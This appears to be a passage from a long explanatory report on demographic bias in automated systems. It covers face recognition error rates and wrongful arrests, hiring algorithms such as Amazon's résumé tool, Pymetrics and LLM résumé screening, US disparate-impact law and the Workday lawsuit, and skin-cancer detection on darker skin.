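| Checking visa applicants for earlier applications under other names | The applicant, whom officials may accuse of fraud | The country, which may admit someone it had refused |
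| Scanning a crowd for people on a watchlist | A bystander, whom police may stop | The public, if a dangerous person goes unnoticed |

### Small error rates in large databases

A search gives the software many chances to make a false match. If the false match rate for one comparison is f, and each comparison is independent, the probability that a search of N photographs returns at least one wrong person is:

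P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The probability that a search falsely matches someone is close to the software's false match rate multiplied by the number of photographs searched, as long as the result is well below 1. In NIST's example, a casino compares its visitors with photographs of 500 known cheats, using software with a false match rate of one in a million. The probability of a false match is then about 1 in 2,000 per visitor, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day should expect about five false alarms daily.

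The British police database holds more than 19 million custody photos. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search for someone who isn't in it would return about 19 wrong people on average. An operator can raise the threshold to prevent this, but will then miss more people who are in the database. This calculation doesn't apply to every product, because some algorithms adjust their scores to the database and keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as it grows.

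The false match rate also differs between groups. NIST measured one algorithm at a single threshold and found a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. At those rates, searching 1,000 photographs of people from the same group as the person sought would return a wrong candidate about once in 16 searches for the Polish men, and about 14 wrong candidates in every search for the Nigerian women.

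### NIST's 2019 study

In December 2019, NIST published its first large study of these differences, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka 2019). It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. NIST did the study partly because many people were citing tests of gender classification, including Gender Shades, as evidence about face recognition.

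False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rate, and the rates for African Americans and Asians were also elevated. Women's false match rates were two to five times men's.

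Missed matches followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots, but in the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues attributed the contrast to image quality, because police take mugshots with equipment set up to photograph people of all races well. For much of the undersampled majority, the larger problem was that software mistook them for other people, and a test that counted only missed matches would not detect this.

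Several algorithms developed in China did not have the usual excess of false matches on East Asian faces, and some had lower false match rates on them than on white faces. East Asian faces are therefore not inherently harder for software to tell apart. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more of them. This fits the later experiment in which leaving Asian faces out of the training data more than doubled the error rate on them.

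The evidence is indirect, because NIST did not see the training data and used the developer's location as a stand-in for it. Chinese developers may also have tested and adjusted their software more carefully on East Asian faces. But the result is hard to explain if facial anatomy or skin color alone causes the gap.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has since become much better at finding people who are in a database. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) described adding his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first when he searched with later pictures of himself, including one in full profile. He said a leading algorithm would always succeed if the photographs were good and not taken too far apart in time, though he listed demographics among the caveats.

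A wrongful accusation usually begins with a search for someone who is not in the database. NIST's demographic results, updated in December 2025, cover such searches in a database of border photographs of about 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and West Africa. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database returned a false match.

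NIST charted the results of 38 algorithms at these thresholds. For the median algorithm, about 8 percent of searches for East Asian women wrongly returned another East Asian woman, 40 times the rate for Eastern European women. The rate was about 4 percent for West African women and less than 0.1 percent for Eastern European men.

The size of each group in the database distorts this comparison, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and region. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If we divide by these numbers, the median false match rate per comparison is about 12 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women.

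The best algorithms have far smaller disparities between groups. NIST cites one algorithm for which no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, and another for which the rate for East Asian women was 200 times as high. A police force that buys the first spreads the risk of misidentification much more evenly than one that buys the second, even if both algorithms are good at finding people who are in the database.

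Overall rankings don't show this difference. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's identification benchmark. A buyer would still need the algorithm's false match rate for each group at the threshold the buyer plans to use.

NIST now attributes the uneven false matches to algorithms that developers trained neither on diverse data nor to equalize false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says only that underrepresentation in training data can cause the differences. This more cautious claim is better supported, because NIST tests finished algorithms and doesn't retrain them.

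### Skin reflectance and cameras

Photography has a much clearer effect on missed matches. In 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 11 commercial systems for photographing faces on 363 volunteers. Researchers used a leading recognition algorithm to compare the new pictures with earlier ones of the same people. They also measured how much light each person's skin reflected.

Volunteers with darker skin had lower similarity scores and took longer to get through the systems. Skin reflectance predicted these effects better than self-reported race. All the systems used the same recognition algorithm, but the effect on similarity scores varied between them and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. The camera system therefore caused much of the difference, and a border agency could reduce it without changing its recognition software.

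Height can matter in the same way. A camera that doesn't adjust to a very tall or short traveler photographs the face at an angle, which makes a missed match more likely.

Better cameras would not eliminate false matches. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell such products, argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that image quality has been the main source of errors. That fairly describes missed matches. But NIST found the large differences in false match rates in well-lit frontal portraits, and it says researchers have not yet established whether poor pictures make those differences larger or smaller.

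### The test of British police searches

On December 5, 2025, the British government published a test of the software that police forces use to search custody photos. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 of these retrospective searches in England and Wales in 2024. According to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*, officers send pictures from sources such as security cameras and doorbells to someone trained to use the system.

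The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test. At a lower threshold, 0.04 percent of searches returned a false match for white people, compared with 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. Morning Star reported a rate of 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

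If police ran 10,000 searches for each group, all for people who were not in the database, these rates would produce false matches in four searches for white people, 400 for Asian people, 40 for Black men and 990 for Black women. The single figure for Black people hides the difference between men and women, as the figure for darker-skinned people did in Gender Shades. A false match in this test was a name for an officer to check, so these are not rates of wrongful arrest.

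The police had known about the problem for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the leaders reversed the decision the following month.

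Some of the lost leads would have pointed to real offenders, so the higher threshold had a drawback for victims of crime. But by reversing it, the police kept those leads and harmed innocent people, with Black women suffering far more than their share of that harm.

In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, and called it disappointing that the office had not been told sooner. Quinn reported that the regulator asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity."

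The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. It also commissioned the laboratory to test an Idemia algorithm for a new national face-matching service. A test can find no significant difference because it included too few searches to detect one. If 1,000 searches for people from one group return no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, more than seven times the old system's rate for white people.

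Live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, has a better record in London. The Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. Ten false alerts are too few to compare groups reliably. The result also depends on the force's threshold of 0.6. Computer Weekly reported that in an earlier test by the National Physical Laboratory, false matches became more common at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, with a significantly larger increase for Black people than for white or Asian people.

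### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. Face recognition software had linked a blurry picture from the store's security video to his old driver's license photo. Police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and the contractor picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours.

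Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023 after a face recognition error. She was eight months pregnant, but the suspect in surveillance footage was not, according to the Federation of American Scientists. She was detained for 11 hours. As of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States were linked to face recognition errors.

In both cases, the software suggested the wrong person and the police failed to check the suggestion properly. The software's error may have been unavoidable, because many police systems have no minimum score for a match and always return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however poor the matches. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. Grother and colleagues therefore consider differences in the algorithm's false match rates immaterial in such searches, and say that how well people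 review the list matters instead.

People are not very good at comparing strangers' faces. Grother says that software is far better, especially when the people are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. People can still be better at ruling out a match, for instance by noticing a small mark that appears in only one picture.

A lineup held after a face recognition search is also weak evidence. The software has picked the candidate out of perhaps millions of people because he looks like the culprit, so a witness may well choose him even if he is innocent. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as an alibi or phone location data, is a much better check. Woodruff's pregnancy should have been enough to rule her out.

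These cases can't show how much demographic bias contributed. A search like the one that led to Williams could also have wrongly matched a white man, and nobody has a complete count of searches and wrongful arrests by race. NIST's results make bias a plausible cause, but officers could have prevented both arrests by looking for independent evidence, whatever caused the matches.

### Arrest databases and oversampling

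Groups that are scarce in training data may be overrepresented in police databases. Black people are about 14 percent of Americans but accounted for about 27 percent of arrests in 2019, according to FBI statistics. If arrest-photo databases had the same proportions, Black people's share of them would be about 1.9 times their share of the population. Arrests are only a rough guide to who is in these databases, because the same person can be arrested several times.

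Every search compares the suspect's picture with those of everyone in the database, including people who have never been convicted of a crime. If Black Americans were 1.9 times as likely as the average American to be in the database, their risk of a false match would be 1.9 times as high, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. If the false match rate were also ten times as high for them, their risk would be about 19 times as high.

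The number of people from each group in the database matters too. In a formula that NIST (2022) sets out, the probability of a false match for someone from group i is approximately:

P_i ≈ f_i1 × n_1 + f_i2 × n_2 + …

Here n_1 is the number of people from group 1 in the database, and f_i1 is the rate at which people from group i falsely match them. Suppose a database has 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and that women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in 10 million, and nobody matches the other sex. The formula gives about a 20 percent chance of a false match in a search for a woman and 0.8 percent in a search for a man, although women are a fifth of the database. Doubling the number of women would roughly double their risk.

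Adding pictures of a group to training data can help face recognition software tell members of the group apart, but adding them to a police database gives the software more chances to mistake one member for another.

### The dispute over police use

Supporters argue that the best systems are now accurate enough for police to use with safeguards. The Security Industry Association says modern face recognition is highly accurate, and that the worst algorithms in NIST's tests are less likely to reach the market. Sarah Jones, Britain's policing minister, has called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. A ban would leave some crimes unsolved, and it would not end wrongful arrests, because human witnesses also misidentify people.

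The London figures support this view for live searches with a suitable threshold. NIST's advice suggests a further safeguard, setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate instead of for the average. But British police leaders adopted a stricter threshold and abandoned it within a month, so thresholds are not a dependable safeguard if police can drop them without telling the regulator.

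Opponents of face recognition object to more than its errors. Buolamwini's warning that accurate systems can be abused applies especially to the police, because greater accuracy would make it easier for them to identify everyone at a protest. It would also do nothing about the overrepresentation of some groups in arrest databases, or about a decision to place cameras mainly in their neighborhoods.

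Private operators can do similar harm. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters. False matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found higher false match rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology for five years.

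The European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. In the United States, San Francisco banned police use in 2019, other cities followed, and about 15 states had laws restricting it by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or on a lineup that follows directly from one.

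Britain has been expanding police use of face recognition while it reconsiders the rules. According to the APCC (2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, the government opened a consultation on the technology the day it published the test results. It was also preparing to introduce live cameras nationwide and to let police search passport and immigration photos. Passport photos represent the population better than custody photos do, but searching them would expose millions of people who have never been arrested to the risk of a false match.

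## Hiring and the management of workers

Employers use software to choose whom to interview and to monitor their workers. A hiring program usually learns from an employer's past choices, so it can be unfair to women or people of color even if its records leave nobody out.

### Amazon's résumé tool

In 2014, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to automate its search for job candidates. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report that relied on five anonymous insiders, describes the software. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The software gave each candidate one to five stars. It learned from ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men.

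By 2015, Amazon knew that the software did not treat men and women alike when it rated candidates for technical jobs. The software lowered the scores of résumés that contained the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," and of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured," which male engineers used more often. Amazon made the software neutral to particular terms but could not be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

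The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Recruiters looked at the software's recommendations but didn't rely on them alone, so we can't tell whether any woman missed out on a job because of it. The software also often recommended unqualified people, so it would have been a poor tool even without the bias.

The bias could have come from the scarcity of women in the records, from label bias, meaning that the company had judged women unfairly in the past, or from both. The Reuters sources described the scarcity but not how Amazon marked a résumé as successful, so the label bias is an inference. In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini treats the data as a true reflection of a society that had favored men.

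To separate the two faults, suppose that half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job would do it well. A program estimates women's chance of success from the share of past female applicants whom managers approved. That share would be 50 percent if the managers were fair and 30 percent if they were biased. The typical error in the table is the standard error, which measures how far chance alone would usually move the estimate.

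| Women in the records | Managers' judgments | Estimate for women | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fair | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 900 | Fair | 50% | 1.7 points |
| 100 | Biased | 30% | 4.6 points |
| 900 | Biased | 30% | 1.5 points |

Adding 800 women makes the estimate more precise in both cases, but with biased managers it is still 20 points too low.

Scarcity does more damage if a program looks for résumés that resemble those of past hires. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, Goodman argues that such a program is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Suppose the word "women's" appears on 10 percent of women's résumés and on no men's. If women are 10 percent of past hires, the word appears on 1 percent of the hires' résumés. If the program compares these with résumés from the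 general public, half of which are women's, the word appears on 5 percent of the comparison résumés. The program will then count the word against a candidate, even if managers hired fairly and there were few women among the hires because few had applied.

Adding the résumés of successful women would help in that design, because the word would then be more common among the examples of success. An engineer therefore needs to know both what a program compares and how many women are in its data before deciding whether more data will fix it.

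### Video interviews and driver checks

HireVue, an American company, sold software that scored recorded job interviews by analyzing applicants' facial movements, what they said and how they said it. Buolamwini warned in 2018 that the errors she had found in face-analysis software raised doubts about using it to judge job applicants. Such a system could have both faults in the Amazon example. It might track darker faces less reliably and learn from managers' biased ratings of their staff.

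In January 2021, after a privacy group had complained to federal regulators, HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. The company said its research had found that visual analysis added little to what it could predict from applicants' words. If so, applicants had risked having their faces misread for almost no gain in accuracy. HireVue continued to score what applicants said, so they can still lose points if the software transcribes their speech badly.

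Companies can also use software to decide whether people may keep working. Uber's selfie checks are a case of exclusion overhead, the extra effort a system requires from people its makers did not design it for. Even a low error rate adds up over repeated checks. The transgender driver in Buolamwini's testimony reported about 100 checks. Over 100 checks, a driver whom the software wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly rejected at least once. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent.

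A driver who fails a face check may pass on a second try within minutes, but a suspended driver loses all income from the app. In Britain, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to his account in 2021 after failed face checks. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the equality regulator. Uber settled it in March 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was less accurate for him because of his race. Uber maintained that people reviewed the results, but human review protects drivers only if the reviewers are willing to overrule the software.

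### The Pymetrics study

Pymetrics, now owned by Harver, tests applicants with online games instead of reading their résumés. It designed the games to measure traits such as appetite for risk, speed of thinking and altruism. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

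To build a model for a job, the company used the game results of at least 50 current employees as examples of success and compared them with random profiles from its database. The model therefore selected for resemblance to existing staff. It scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. A typical position drew about 2,400 applications, so employers were unlikely to reconsider the people it had not recommended.

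The researchers judged the results by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American discrimination law that divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if chance is unlikely to explain it. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people, 56.8 percent from Hispanic people, 53.3 percent from Asian people and 52.5 percent from Black people. The ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion.

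However, the federal guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. An invented example with two jobs shows why this matters.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.25 |
| Both jobs | 400 of 800 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |

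Job A fails the rule, but the combined figures pass it. To check whether chance could explain the gap at Job A, we divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. For Job A, z is −3.6, well beyond the usual threshold of ±1.96. With the same rates but a tenth as many applicants, z would be only −1.1, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

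When Bommasani and colleagues tested every position that had enough applicants, 10.6 percent of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, 5.3 percent for Asian applicants, 0.8 percent for Hispanic applicants and 0.5 percent for white applicants. These figures are corrected for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. Without that correction, 17.6 percent of positions failed for Black applicants.

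The failing positions attracted many applicants, so they received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black people and 14.7 percent of those from Asian people. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

Only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted the harm, because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did so. They have probably undercounted the people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

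*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Harver did not respond to a request for comment. To prevent such disparities, Pymetrics had aimed to correct each model for bias during development and used games that don't ask about race. The results show that these precautions were not enough, perhaps because behavior in the games can be a proxy for race, or because the applicants differed from the people the company had used to check its models.

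These disparities could come from undersampling, since a model trained on a mostly white staff would have few Black employees among its examples of success. But the study can't confirm this because it does not give the racial makeup of the employees Pymetrics used to train each model. Asian applicants fared worse than white applicants even though they were the largest racial group among those who stated their race. Having many applicants does not help a group if the employer's chosen examples include few of its members. It could even hurt if many of the random profiles used for contrast come from that group.

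### Rejection by many employers at once

A single vendor's software can also lead many employers to reject the same person. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Somebody who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score from both.

Even different models tended to reject the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If every model rejected 41.8 percent of applicants independently, only about 3 percent would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴). Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all of them, while the same calculation gives about 1 in 6,000. These comparisons are rough because some positions are much more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found many more people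 rejected everywhere than independence would predict when they used each position's actual rejection rate.

Bommasani and colleagues then compared the Pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections in the Pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by one vendor.

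The comparison favors the study's explanation too much, because the economists had made their invented applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Some people would fail repeatedly even if every employer ran a separate, fair test. The study acknowledges that it has no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so it can't show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor. Its finding of racial disparities under the four-fifths rule does not depend on such a measure.

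To see whether the rejected people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had Pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies to every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had also assessed people with similar applications. Under that limit, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

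Pymetrics is only one vendor, and its games may behave differently from software that screens résumés. The risk of repeated rejection could be greater with larger vendors. As of May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms.

### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to compare résumés with a job description. Researchers audit these models by changing only the name on a résumé, so any consistent difference in the result must come from the name.

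*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models on more than 500 résumés and more than 500 job descriptions. The models turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close their lists are to the job description's. They significantly favored names associated with white people in 85.1 percent of tests and women's names in 11.1 percent. Black men fared worst, and in some comparisons they were at a disadvantage in every test.

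Most studies of chatbots in 2025 found a preference for women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower ones. The differences were small and would change a candidate's probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

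David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) had 22 language models choose between a man's and a woman's résumé for 70 professions. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, although Rozado had swapped the names so that neither sex had better qualifications. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time. The order of the résumés therefore affected the choice more than the candidates' sex did, which is a good reason not to let such a model make the decision.

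Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models which seemed fair in simple tests became biased when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The models favored Black people over white people and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent. When the researchers removed information about race and sex from the models' internal calculations, the gaps usually fell below 1 percent.

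All of these audits used models from 2025 or earlier, so the models that employers use today may lean in another direction.

If undersampling in the training data always lowered a group's scores, models trained on similar web text should not favor Black candidates in one study and white candidates in another. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Wilson and Caliskan's models measured how similar texts were, while developers train chatbots further by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. That training might overcorrect for discrimination against women, leading a chatbot to favor them.

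Scarcity may still have some influence. Wilson and Caliskan found that the frequency of a name in a large body of text affected which résumés their models selected. But the theory most directly predicts less accurate judgments about a group that is underrepresented in the data, and inaccurate scores can be too high as well as too low. Suppose that ability in two groups follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the random error in a program's scores has a standard deviation of 1 for one group and 0.5 for the other. If an employer interviews only people who score at least 2 points above average, it will interview 7.9 percent of the group with noisier scores and 3.7 percent of the other. The group with noisier scores gets more interviews, but the program is worse at picking out its best members.

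Comparing résumés that differ only in the applicant's name can't reveal this kind of error. A model might treat the names Emily and Lakisha alike and still misjudge a degree from a historically Black college or experience at a Nigerian company. To detect such errors, researchers would need real applicants from each group and some independent measure of how well they did the job.

### Disparate impact in American law

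Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded more Black people than white people. The Court held that the company could be liable even if it had not intended to discriminate, a form of liability lawyers call disparate impact.

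Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991. A case that gets far enough now goes through three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

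A ratio below 0.8 therefore supports the first step but does not prove a violation. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the Pymetrics models predicted good work, or whether a less discriminatory model would have done as well, so their study does not show that any employer broke the law.

The federal government has turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump signed an order in April 2025 directing agencies to stop using it in civil rights enforcement. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further with *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that calls the government's 1978 hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional.

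The office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will base decisions on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The concern applies to hiring software too, because a vendor that adjusts a model until each race has a similar selection rate is taking race into account.

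The office holds that disparate impact should count only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. That standard would not cover many of the problems hiring software can cause, because a company that trains a model on data about its own staff may exclude people without meaning to or knowing it. *Griggs* was meant to address such cases.

The office also says that courts should presume that selection tests are related to the job, and that workers must prove both that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally good alternative exists. The presumption could decide cases about hiring software, because applicants can't see how well a vendor's scores predict performance. The Pymetrics researchers couldn't either, even with millions of records. If employers don't have to produce that evidence, workers may have no way to get it.

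Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the opinion does not change the statute and that workers can still sue. But agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines themselves. The commission later sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

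### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits matter more as federal enforcement recedes. The most closely watched is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's tools.

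The first dispute was whether someone can sue a software vendor for an employer's decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because Workday did not recruit candidates. The court accepted, however, that Workday could be an agent of its customers if they had delegated their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants to it. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted.

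In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In March 2026, she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday responded that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Excluding such traits does not rule out unequal results, since the Pymetrics models recommended Black applicants less often even though they did not use race as an input.

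More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it said could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers switch on and configure its features themselves, and that no evidence shows the software scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

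That comparison is weak evidence in Workday's favor. People join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their accounts would consist mostly of rejections whether or not the software had any effect. A proper test would compare the success rates of all applicants, by group, with the feature on and off. This would be difficult to do for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday handed over did not include it. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

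### State and city rules

In 2021, New York City passed the first American law aimed directly at hiring algorithms. It requires employers that use these algorithms to commission an independent bias audit and publish the impact ratios. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the fines at up to $1,500 per violation per day and notes that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. A basic weakness of the law, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether it applies to them.

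They also criticize the city's guidance to auditors, which appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers and positions before calculating the ratios. Under that method, the two invented jobs above would have a ratio of 0.90 and pass, and Pymetrics would pass too.

Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut can no longer defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that AI made the decision or by blaming the vendor. An applicant still has to discover that software was involved and show that it treated people like them worse.

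## Medicine, speech, road safety and welfare

Software can fail a group of people because its data include too few of them, because officials record them more closely than other people, or because it was designed to predict the wrong outcome. Collecting more data about the group helps when its members are missing. It does little to fix a badly chosen outcome, and it can add to suspicion of a group that officials already watch too closely.

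### Skin disease

Programs that look for skin cancer in photographs learn largely from public image collections. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, counted 106,950 images in 21 open collections, which gave the skin type for only 2,436. Ten of those images showed type V skin and one showed type VI, the darkest type on the Fitzpatrick scale. These 11 images are 0.45 percent of the 2,436, so even if only 5 percent of a clinic's patients had these skin types, their representation ratio would be 0.09.

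The images with a known skin type came from one Brazilian and two Portuguese collections, so skin types in the remaining images could be either more or less varied. The skew is partly due to melanoma being much more common in people with light skin. But a program for general use needs examples of cancer on dark skin, where doctors tend to find it later.

To measure the effect of the shortage, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied. The correct diagnoses therefore came from tissue samples rather than visual judgment. The researchers matched the 208 images of skin types I and II with the 207 of types V and VI by diagnosis, age and sex.

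They tested three programs. The table gives each program's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Program | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Types I–II after retraining | Types V–VI after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | not retrained | not retrained |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
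| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With a cutoff chosen on its original test data, DeepDerm detected 69 percent of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23 percent of those on the darkest. Further training on the new photographs closed the gap and improved the results for every skin tone. This is good evidence that a few hundred photographs can make a large difference, but the training and test photographs came from the same clinics, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

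Label bias also affects skin images, and more pictures would not fix it. Developers often use dermatologists' judgments by eye as the correct answers in training. When dermatologists judged the same photographs this way, they recognized 72 percent of the cancers on the lightest skin and 59 percent on the darkest.

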